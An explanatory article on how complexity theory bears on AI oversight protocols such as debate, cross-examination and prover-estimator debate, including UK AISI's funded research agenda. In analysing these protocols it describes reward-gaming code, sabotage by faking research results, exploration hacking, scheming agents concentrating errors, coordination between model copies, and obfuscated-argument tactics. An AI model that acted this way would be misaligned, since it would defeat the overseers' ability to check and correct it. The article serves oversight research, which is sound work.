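# Debate and other AI oversight protocols: what complexity theory can guarantee

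## What would it mean to prove that a weak judge can supervise a strong AI?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check by themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge decides which argued better, and the winner gets the reward. Debate is one of several oversight protocols, which are rules for how a weaker, trusted party interacts with a powerful system that nobody yet has reason to trust.

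Developers need such rules because of how they train AI models. A model produces an answer, a person (or a program that imitates people's ratings) scores it, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. This works as long as the scorer can tell good answers from bad ones. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it what the code will do. These judges reward code that looks right, so the model learns to write such code whether or not it is right. Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding good behavior that humans cannot efficiently judge.

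Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take, has an older model of this situation. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier must reach the right answer by questioning a powerful prover who may be lying. Since 2018 researchers have tried to extend the idea to a human verifier and an AI prover.

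### The Alignment Project

UK AISI, part of the British government, launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund of just over £15 million, in July 2025. It announced the first 60 awards in February 2026, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the fund had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK government promised a second round for summer 2026 in a press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI now says on the project's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants.

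Complexity theory is on the fund's agenda. In UK AISI's list of advisers, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln argues for proofs because a solution has to hold up under optimization pressure. A test checks only some of a system's behavior, while training searches for whatever earns reward, including flaws the test missed. A proof can in principle cover every strategy the search might find.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten open problems about debate. Most of them concern prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol in which one AI splits a claim into subclaims and the other puts a probability on each. Among the things the institute wants to know are these:

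- The estimator's computing needs grow with the depth of the argument, the number of subclaims at each step, and the accuracy required. Can anyone remove one of these factors, or prove that it has to be there?
- The 2025 theorems apply only to stable arguments, meaning those in which small errors in the parts do not tip the conclusion. Is there a better definition of stability, or a way to turn an unstable argument into a stable one, much as error-correcting codes do for data?
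- In the 2018 version the players could answer each other with counterarguments, and the 2025 version dropped this. Can a protocol bring counterarguments back without losing what the newer one gained?
- The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. Can the players reach honest answers with less?
- People make the same mistakes in the same places. Can a protocol keep a debater from steering the argument toward them?

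The institute also asks for theorems about honesty, a weaker property than correctness. When a question has no perfect answer, the current theorems guarantee nothing about what a debate will produce, and it would be useful to know that the model had at least given its best guess.

### Debaters, a judge and a black box

A proof needs exact definitions, and the usual ones simplify a good deal. The question becomes whether some text *x* has a certain property. For example, *x* might be a program, and the property might be that no input makes it crash. Two debaters take sides, with Alice arguing for yes and Bob for no. Papers in the interactive-proof tradition call the debaters provers and the judge a verifier.

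The judge runs in polynomial time. If the question is *n* symbols long, the judge's number of steps can grow like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, but not exponentially, like 2ⁿ. When *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The proofs treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that anyone in the protocol can ask a single question and that returns the answer a person would give. Because people are inconsistent, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) has the oracle *H* draw its answer from a probability distribution. The paper defines the correct answer as the one a huge computation *M* would reach by working through every argument and counterargument and consulting *H* at the end of each line. *M*'s answer is assumed to be safe, but *M* is far too large to run. Debate is a way to get *M*'s answer while skipping nearly all of its steps. The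 theorems are therefore about agreement with *M* and don't establish that *M* itself deserves trust.

A good protocol is complete and sound. Completeness means that a debater defending a correct answer can win whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater defending a wrong answer loses, or at least earns less, against a suitable honest opponent. Debate needs this opponent for soundness, whereas in a classical interactive proof the verifier alone catches a lying prover with high probability.

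### What Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge reads the exchange and names a winner. In the paper's informal example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The full case for either place is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. The judge sees only one path through it, made up of the statements each agent thought were strongest.

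Debate depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this holds for people arguing in English is an empirical question. For intuition, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and asked which problems debate could settle.

The judge alone can solve the problems in P. If Alice can make a single statement, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob can then reply, the question becomes "is there a statement by Alice such that for all replies by Bob the judge approves?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

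For example, Alice and Bob might debate a claim about a formula φ with 30 variables, each 0 or 1. Alice says that there is an *x*₁ such that for all *x*₂ there is an *x*₃ such that for all *x*₄, and so on up to *x*₃₀, φ is true. There are 2³⁰ possible assignments, or about 1.07 billion. Alice picks the 15 variables that follow "there is", and Bob picks the 15 that follow "for all". They take turns in order, each seeing the choices made so far. The judge then plugs the resulting assignment into φ, and Alice wins if φ is true. Given what "there is" and "for all" mean, the claim is true exactly when Alice has a strategy that wins whatever Bob picks. The judge has to check only one assignment in this debate. Without Bob, Alice would have to write down her replies to every sequence of choices he could make, and the judge would have to check all 32,768 resulting assignments.

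Now let φ be the condition that the number of ones is even. Half of the billion assignments satisfy it, so checking one at random doesn't help the judge decide whether the claim is true. The claim is false, because Bob moves last and can always make the count odd. He wins if he plays competently, but if he blunders on *x*₃₀, Alice wins and the judge accepts a false claim. The theorem assumes optimal play, and the judge can't tell from one finished game whether play was optimal.

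The general proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula. The converse also holds, so the class is exactly PSPACE. A machine with little memory can work out who wins by trying the lines of play one at a time and storing only the current line and a few notes.

Irving and colleagues give a more natural case, counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half the same way. For *n* = 30, one number is left after thirty rounds, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from this test, the judge only adds and subtracts.

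Alice can know the counts because the 2018 theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side may need exponentially many steps to play its part. Irving and colleagues call their 2018 complexity results analogies and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that, in theory at least, a weak judge need not be the bottleneck. They also ran one small experiment, in which the judge was a program that classified images of handwritten digits from a few pixels and the agents chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose a misleading pixel but could not fake one, an advantage that a judge of spoken or written arguments rarely has.

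### Why the proof must survive a black box

The judge could compute φ in the worked example, but in the intended use the last step is a human judgment, such as whether a paragraph is misleading, so φ contains calls to the oracle *H*. A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party is given the same black-box oracle, for any choice of oracle. A theorem that does not relativize may depend on inspecting how φ is computed, and nobody can inspect human judgment in the way the proof would require.

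The test rules out interactive proofs, which would otherwise be much better than debate because they need only one debater, however malicious, and so make Bob unnecessary. IP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time judge with access to random numbers can settle by questioning a single prover. In work published in 1992, Adi Shamir built on a technique of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan to prove that IP = PSPACE, so one debater is enough to reach PSPACE.

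The proof turns logic into arithmetic. "*x* and *y*" becomes the product *xy*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The resulting polynomial agrees with the formula on zeros and ones, but it also has values at other points, such as *x* = 17. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The prover sends polynomials that summarize the formula over many assignments. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if the prover sends a false one, a judge who checks a random point will very probably find a mismatch.

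This method fails when the formula includes a human's judgment. A person can say whether a paragraph is misleading, but not what the answer would be if the first bit of the paragraph were 17, so the judge has no value to check the prover's claim against.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that the two classes differ for almost all oracles, which rules out another proof that avoids the difficulty. With such an oracle, a single prover cannot even handle all of co-NP, which contains claims of the form "nothing here has this property". For example, suppose the prover claims that none of 2³⁰ possible questions would draw a "yes" from the oracle, when in fact exactly one would. A lying prover can behave just as an honest one would if the claim were true, and each query the judge makes has about one chance in a billion of hitting the exception. A second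 debater can name the exception, and the judge can check it with one query.

Complexity theorists once read too much into a similar warning. Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which co-NP has no interactive proofs. A few years later, IP = PSPACE showed that co-NP does have them without oracles. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* recalls that this surprised the field. The oracle result was a poor guide for ordinary formulas, but it is the relevant one for oversight, where the oracle is part of the problem.

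The debate theorem passes the test with no extra work. Alice and Bob pick their variables as before, and the judge's one evaluation of φ now includes some questions to *H*. Nothing else in the proof depends on what φ contains. But a designer who gives up the arithmetic has to rely on Bob, which means assuming that the second AI is trying to win and is capable of winning.

The rule does not apply when the judge is a program whose code everyone can read, such as one that checks formal mathematical proofs, so the arithmetic methods can still be used there. Relativizing is also only a minimum requirement. It allows for our ignorance of how people judge, but the theorem still assumes that the debaters know everything. Real debaters may be unable to find the flaw in an argument even when they are sure it has one.

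### What is left over when the theorem is true

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes where a theorem of this sort would fit in an argument for deploying a real system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in this paper is an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacenter with no outside connection and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the datacenter.

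The argument makes four main claims. First, training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither could do better by changing its policy. Second, in any such equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a small fraction of cases. Third, the error rate stays low after deployment because debates and retraining continue. Fourth, errors at that rate cannot add up to a disaster.

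Proofs mainly support the second claim, by showing that the result of a debate matches what the expensive computation *M* would have produced, give or take a small disturbance. They also support part of the first claim, that efficient players in equilibrium exist, but they do not show that training finds them. Developers can watch for when further training stops improving a model, but a model could also plateau because it is holding back. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids certain strong moves, such as a counterargument it hides from humans, so that training never reinforces them. One check they suggest is to stop training one debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob, against her. If her reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. They say they do not know how to get robust guarantees here.

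Whether a given error rate is tolerable depends on the setting. Suppose a run takes 1,000 actions, one action in a thousand is bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in one run would be about one in nine million. But a scheming system would concentrate its bad actions. Over a thousand runs, the same rate allows a thousand of them, enough to corrupt every action in one run. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat every error as a worst case and rely on resets to stop runs from coordinating, though they grant that copies of the same model might coordinate anyway. This argument fails where a single bad action can do great harm, and they offer only early ideas for replacing it. They judge that no strong safety case of this type is possible with current techniques.

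### When the judge is wrong in a pattern

More sampling can correct random mistakes by human judges, but not systematic ones, because asking again brings the same wrong answer. Irving gives an example: many organizations plan to use oversight protocols on AI-generated safety research, and people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. If *H* has that bias, *M*'s answer may be wrong before the debate even starts, and a debate that reproduces *M* perfectly will reproduce the error.

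The evidence so far doesn't suggest that this effect is small. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols seemed to succeed. They found that part of that success probably came from human evaluators knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that optimization pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

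Irving's 2025 post proposes a partial remedy. The remedy assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, drawn from a known distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob marks up to a fraction ε of the questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the human answer with any answer.

Suppose there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can mark 1,000. If Alice defends a falsehood that depends on human mistakes, Bob marks and corrects the mistakes. If she defends a truth that depends on a single human answer, he can mark that answer and she loses despite being right, which is the scheme's drawback. If any one of 5,000 different answers would be enough to support her, he cannot mark them all. When both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors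 in an ε-fraction of the answers.

Bob's list of marked questions is far too long to state in a debate. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, one question at a time, whether it would mark that question. Testing the copy on a sample of questions would check that it does not mark them too often. The copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving is not sure how to avoid that.

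The choice of distribution is a harder problem. People may correctly answer 99.9% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer the argument to strange questions, nearly all of them among the 0.1% that people get wrong. Measuring errors on the questions that debates actually produce would address this, and those questions can be observed, but the assumption that people answer nearly all of them correctly is then much less plausible.

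Wei Dai raised two further objections in reply to the post. First, Bob sees the topic before he marks anything, so he might mark every question that bears on it and still use only a tiny part of his allowance. Very few true claims would then survive. Second, many of the questions have no known right answer to compare people's answers with, so it is unclear how anyone would measure ε. Irving replied to the second objection that a larger team with more time can sometimes supply better answers to compare against. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He did not think much of this option. It finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, which may well be smaller than the rate at which people are wrong.

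## What can be guaranteed if the debaters write out the whole argument?

In the 2018 debate theorem, the honest debater may need exponential time. If the formula has 300 variables instead of 30, Alice can be right that she has a winning strategy and still lose, because finding her best first move may require searching a tree with 2³⁰⁰ endings. The theorem also doesn't establish which debater has the advantage when both have limited computing time, and it could be the liar.

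Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, covers only questions that a long but feasible computation could settle. Alice has to write that computation down.

### Checking one step

Suppose the computation *M* takes *T* steps, some of which query the human-judgment oracle *H*. Alice says *M*'s answer is yes, and Bob says it is no.

1. Alice writes out the result of every step, ending in "yes".
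2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results that this step uses.
3. The judge reads those few results and checks the step. If the step calls for a human judgment, the judge asks a person. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If the true answer is yes, Alice copies out the real computation, and any step Bob picks will pass. If the true answer is no, a record that ends in "yes" must contain at least one step that does not follow from the results before it. Bob runs *M* himself, finds that step and wins. He has to challenge the faulty step itself, not a later step that relies on its result. If Alice writes that 17 × 3 = 54 and then that 54 + 6 = 60, Bob loses if he challenges the second step, because it is correct given the first.

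This is the simplest use of cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020. It lets the judge read selected parts of the debate and lets everyone question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. Developers can do this with language models by running several copies or by deleting the earlier messages from one model's context. A copy that doesn't know how the debate has gone can't adjust its answers to fit what was said earlier. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Nobody could read such a solution in full, but the copies can answer questions about any part of it.

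Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination, which halves the dispute each round as the prime-counting debate does. Alice states the contents of *M*'s memory at the halfway point, and Bob picks which half to dispute. A million steps take about 20 rounds. The judge then has to check about 20 complete memory states, which is a lot of reading if *M* uses much memory.

### What honesty costs

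With cross-examination, the honest debater needs O(*T* log *T*) time, meaning at most a fixed multiple of *T* log *T*. The logarithmic factor comes from keeping track of where *M* is in its memory. For a million steps it is about 20, so the honest debater needs perhaps 20 times as long as the task itself takes, up to that fixed multiple. The judge needs a constant number of human judgments, however large *T* is. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, so under these assumptions refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The protocol is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

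The motivating example is a model that drafts laws or legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and checking whether a passage means what it should takes human judgment. Having experts read a whole contract to produce one training signal would be far too expensive. With cross-examination, one model defends the contract passage by passage, the other disputes a passage, and a human rater reads the same small number of sentences however long the contract is.

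This works only if the rater can judge the passage from a short excerpt. The judge's time grows in proportion to the length of the question sent to *H*. If a definition on page 700 changes the meaning of a clause on page 3, the question has to include that definition. If nobody can judge the clause without the entire contract, the rater still has to read all of it.

The count of human judgments also leaves out the debaters' own use of *H*. Bob cannot spot a wrong judgment in Alice's record unless he knows what people would have said, so the theorem lets both debaters consult *H* freely. In practice, this requires the models to predict human answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the models, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

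They propose to train the two models against each other, with people settling the disputes. After training, the debates continue without people, and the system accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects. In the 2018 proposal, developers could instead skip the debate after training and just take the answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the honest strategy, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight.

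### When people disagree

So far *H* has always given the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the noisy case, where each judgment comes from a randomly chosen person. *M*'s result is then random too, and Alice claims that it is yes with probability at least 2/3.

At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is yes, and the debaters draw a result with that probability. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, and the result is yes if the remainder is at most Alice's probability. The remainder is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is truly random. Separate copies supply the numbers, so neither side can choose its own after seeing the other's.

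Bob can stop the debate at any step by disputing the probability Alice gives. For example, *M* might be a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and Alice might say that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in the methods of one study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters about that study, and Alice wins if their answers come close to her figure. If Bob never objects, the last step decides the debate. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result raises this to about 98%.

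Noise lets a dishonest Alice shift every probability slightly in the same direction, by too little for the judge's poll to detect. Over *T* steps, errors of about 1/*T* each can add up and change the result. The theorem therefore requires *M* to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that *M* outputs yes changes by less than *K* × δ.

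This excludes programs that greatly amplify small errors in people's answers. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. A program that outputs the answer of one person picked at random has a *K* of about 1, because these errors shift its result by at most 0.1 percentage points. A program that outputs whether the total number of yeses is odd has a *K* in the hundreds, because the same errors make it wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the condition with the same contrast between an average and a parity. Any real estimate of human opinion contains small errors, and they see little point in precisely carrying out a computation that such errors can overturn.

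Every *T*-step computation meets the condition with *K* at about *T*, but the number of human judgments grows like *K*². The protocol therefore saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

### How large a constant can be

When Bob objects to a probability, the published protocol has the judge collect 192·*d*²·log 100 answers, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up and the logarithm is natural. For *K* = 1 this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million human judgments to settle one dispute. For *K* = 10 it is about 2 billion. These numbers do not grow with *T*. But people could carry out *M* themselves with at most *T* judgments, so even at *K* = 1 a disputed debate requires fewer judgments only for tasks of more than about 20 million steps.

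Part of this figure comes from a loose bound in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error that is tighter here than the one in the paper, would reduce the figure to about 3.3 million. Reducing it much further would require a different argument, because at *K* = 1 the judge tests Alice's probability against a tolerance of 1/600, and a poll needs many samples to be that precise.

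The noisy theorem also has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its constants differ from the published ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. According to the project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of questions each player puts to *H*, but not memory use or other running time. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step".

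### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in bits. A problem's debate query complexity is the number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge needs to read to decide the problem correctly.

Suppose a circuit (a network of logic gates with two inputs each) can solve the problem. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂(number of gates) bits, and then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take three more. For a circuit of 2³⁰ gates, a little over a billion, the judge reads 33 bits.

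The same trick reduces how much the judge must read in any debate of the 2018 kind. That judge runs in polynomial time, so a circuit of polynomial size can replace it. Alice writes out the circuit's computation as well, Bob points to a wrong gate in it, and a new judge checks only that gate. The problems that a judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits, where *n* is the length of the question, are exactly the class PSPACE/poly. These are the problems solvable with polynomial memory and a hint of polynomial length that depends only on *n*. No problem outside this class can be decided this way, because a judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, has at most 2ᵏ possible paths to follow. When *k* is a constant multiple of log *n*, the number of paths is polynomial in *n*, so the hint can list them all.

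For a question of a million bits, the 2026 paper shows that the judge needs to read around 20 bits. This is the minimum for a problem whose answer depends on every bit of the question, because a judge who reads *k* bits can reach fewer than 2ᵏ positions. The upper bound depends on how complicated the original judging was. If it took a circuit of *n*³ gates, the theorem guarantees that 63 bits are enough. Letting the judge toss coins hardly lowers the minimum, since a judge who is right two-thirds of the time must still read at least log *n* − 3 bits.

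It would be hard to prove that the judge must read many more bits than the minimum for some feasible problem. If an explicit problem in NP required the judge to read log *n* + 6 bits, any circuit for it would need at least 8*n* gates, since a smaller circuit would let the judge read less. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for circuits solving any explicit problem is about 5*n*, from 2002. Proving a slightly better lower bound for debate would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

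An older theorem gives an even lower count of bits read, but that count excludes what the judge reads of the question. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed that a judge who tosses coins can settle any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, as Drucker recounts in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. Their proof relies on the PCP theorem, which makes it possible to check a written proof by reading a few randomly chosen bits. That theorem fails when the computation can consult a black box.

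These bit counts are not counts of human judgments. The 2026 model assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose circuit everyone knows. Alice needs only ordinary computing power to evaluate a circuit of reasonable size, but to settle PSPACE problems she must also play the original debate perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reading a logarithmic number of bits is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge consults people or is itself an opaque AI model. They have not tested the result on debates between language models.

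### The argument has to exist

Cross-examination reduces how much the judge reads, but Alice still has to write out the whole argument. The doubly-efficient theorems apply only when there is a full argument that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. The same protocols work if Alice proposes the solution herself, such as a research plan with a justification for each step. The time limit then covers only defending the plan, and the theorem assumes that she has already found it.

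A capable model might reach a correct answer without any such argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very powerful systems may do feasible computations that leave no record short enough for a person to check. The theorems cannot help Alice defend such an answer, even if her methods are reliable.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the theorems also treat human judgments as the definition of what is correct. In that paper's protocol, a human performs the checks and may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly, and both rates have to be supplied for each application. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, add that a correct verdict does not limit what else a transcript conveys.

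If both debaters again had unlimited computing power, as in 2018, they would not need a written argument of manageable length. But a dishonest debater could quickly produce an argument that the honest one needs exponential time to refute.

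## What if neither debater can find the flaw in an argument?

Recursive debate is meant for arguments that are too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters explore only a small part of the full argument. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob picks one to dispute. Alice then splits that one, and they continue until a person can judge the remaining piece. If Alice makes nine subclaims at each split and there are five splits, the full argument has 9⁵ = 59,049 pieces at the lowest level, and the judge looks at one. Doubly-efficient debate would require all of them to be written out.

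In the recursive 2018 debate about counting primes, Bob always knows which half to dispute because he has unlimited computing power. With limited power, he may know that Alice's conclusion is false but not know which subclaim to dispute.

### How the problem came up

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, such as being evasive or ambiguous, and rule changes dealt with most of them. No rule change dealt with obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know are flawed although neither can feasibly find the flaw. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied.

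To build an argument with a flaw that neither debater can find, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends the subclaim with another one chosen the same way. After enough repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected so many false assumptions that she can support almost anything. Cross-examination doesn't help much, because she doesn't know which assumptions are false either.

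Honest arguments can look much like flawed ones to the judge. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single node at the bottom, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives a cleaner example. Let *x* be the product of two large random primes, and suppose Alice claims that *x* is prime. Both debaters can quickly show that she is wrong with the Miller-Rabin test, but the test does not produce a factor. Alice divides the range of possible factors into *q* intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he cannot tell which without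 making progress on factoring *x*. If he guesses, Alice divides the interval he chose into *q* smaller ones, and he has to guess again. He will almost certainly end up at a number that does not divide *x*, and lose.

The example needs factoring to be hard, and in 2026 factoring got easier. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle GPUs to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Numbers of 2,048 bits were still out of reach for ordinary computers. In October, *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾* (Rousseau, 2026) proved that an algorithm without randomness can find the smallest prime factor of *N* in time that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *N*. This is still not polynomial in the number of digits, so Bob remains stuck on large enough numbers.

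Barnes and Christiano doubted that factoring itself would fool a judge. The honest debater could point out that checking a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find an error in the test is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. They found no such clue in their physics arguments. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if there were one, which requires the argument to be small, or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps are wrong. In their complexity analogy, limiting the debaters' computing power reduces debate from NEXP to MA, the class of problems for which a judge who can toss coins can check one written proof of manageable length.

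### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to say which subclaim is false. He says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his numbers. The stakes grow by a factor ρ each round, where ρ measures how robust Alice's argument has to be. With the first stake set at 1 point, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. The protocol draws "true" or "false" with Bob's probability, and Alice earns 1 point if the draw matches her answer.
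2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination using these probabilities and works out whether the claim would then hold, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. It subtracts Bob's earlier probability from the result. Alice earns the difference times the stake if she said "too low", and minus that amount if she said "too high". She earns nothing if she said "about right". The stake is now ρ points.
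5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim and ρ times the stake.
6. After *d* splits, Alice names a direction once more. A person judges the remaining subclaim, and this judgment takes the place of the draw. The stake is ρ^(*d*+1) points.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. For example, if he gives a claim a probability of 90% but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%, Alice earns 0.2 times the stake on average by saying "too high" and loses as much by saying "too low".

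Suppose Alice again claims that *x* is prime. She needs to cover only the numbers up to the square root of *x*, where its smaller prime factor must lie, and divides them into nine intervals. Bob gives her main claim a probability of 0, so she earns nothing from the first draw. He then says that exactly one of the nine subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with his probability of 0, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison either.

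Bob gives each interval an 8/9 chance of containing no factor. Suppose the judge could check an interval directly, and Alice picks one at random and says 8/9 is too low. Eight times in nine she is right and earns 1/9 of the stake. The other time she loses 8/9 of it, so on average she earns nothing. Splitting the interval again doesn't help her, because Bob divides the 1/9 probability that it contains a factor equally among nine smaller intervals, giving each 1/81. To profit, Alice would have to know something about where the factor is that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

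### Which true claims survive

Bob could raise the same vague doubt against a true claim, and Alice is safe only if her argument is stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This bound must hold however the errors are correlated.

Suppose the claim is that most of nine drug trials found a benefit, and six of them did. Two errors among the six would overturn the majority. In the worst case, exactly two of the six are wrong each time, with the errors spread evenly among them. Each of the six is then wrong a third of the time, while the majority is wrong every time, so ρ = 3. If all nine trials had found a benefit, five would have to be wrong together to overturn the majority, and ρ would be 9/5, or 1.8. If the claim were instead that all nine trials found a benefit, one error would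 be enough to make it false, and ρ would be 9. Researchers who study yes-or-no functions already knew this quantity as fractional block sensitivity.

With six true trials, ρ = 3 and a single split, the stakes are 1, 3 and 9 points. Suppose Bob gives the true main claim a probability of 0, so Alice loses the first point. She says that 0 is too low. If Bob's numbers for the trials are accurate, they are inconsistent with his 0, and she earns 3 points. To avoid this, he has to make the majority fail in every combination, which requires understating at least one of the six true trials by a third or more. Alice picks that trial and says "too low" again. A person confirms that the trial found a benefit, and she earns at least 9 × 1/3 = 3 points. She would have earned 1 point if Bob had been honest, so he does worse by lying.

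A long mathematical proof doesn't have this protection. Suppose every claim needs all nine of its subclaims, and the stakes still triple at each split. After five splits there are 59,049 pieces, and Bob can say that one of them is false but that he has no idea which. His error on any piece is then 1/59,049. The last stake is 729 points, so Alice earns about 1/81 of a point for telling the truth throughout. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate the rest.

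They also show that Alice can turn an unstable argument into a stable one by voting if she has enough independent evidence for each claim. The protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If Alice counts nine trials that all rely on the same faulty data, the vote is no more reliable than a single trial, and the protocol's safety depends on somebody noticing that the trials share data.

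### What the theorems guarantee

The July 2026 version of the paper proves completeness and soundness as follows, in the points used above.

- Completeness: if Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in a ρ-stable decomposition, she has a strategy that earns at least 1 point on average against any Bob, however much computing power he has.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice chooses, there is a Bob of limited size against whom she earns at most *p* + ε points on average, where *p* is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. The argument does not have to be stable.

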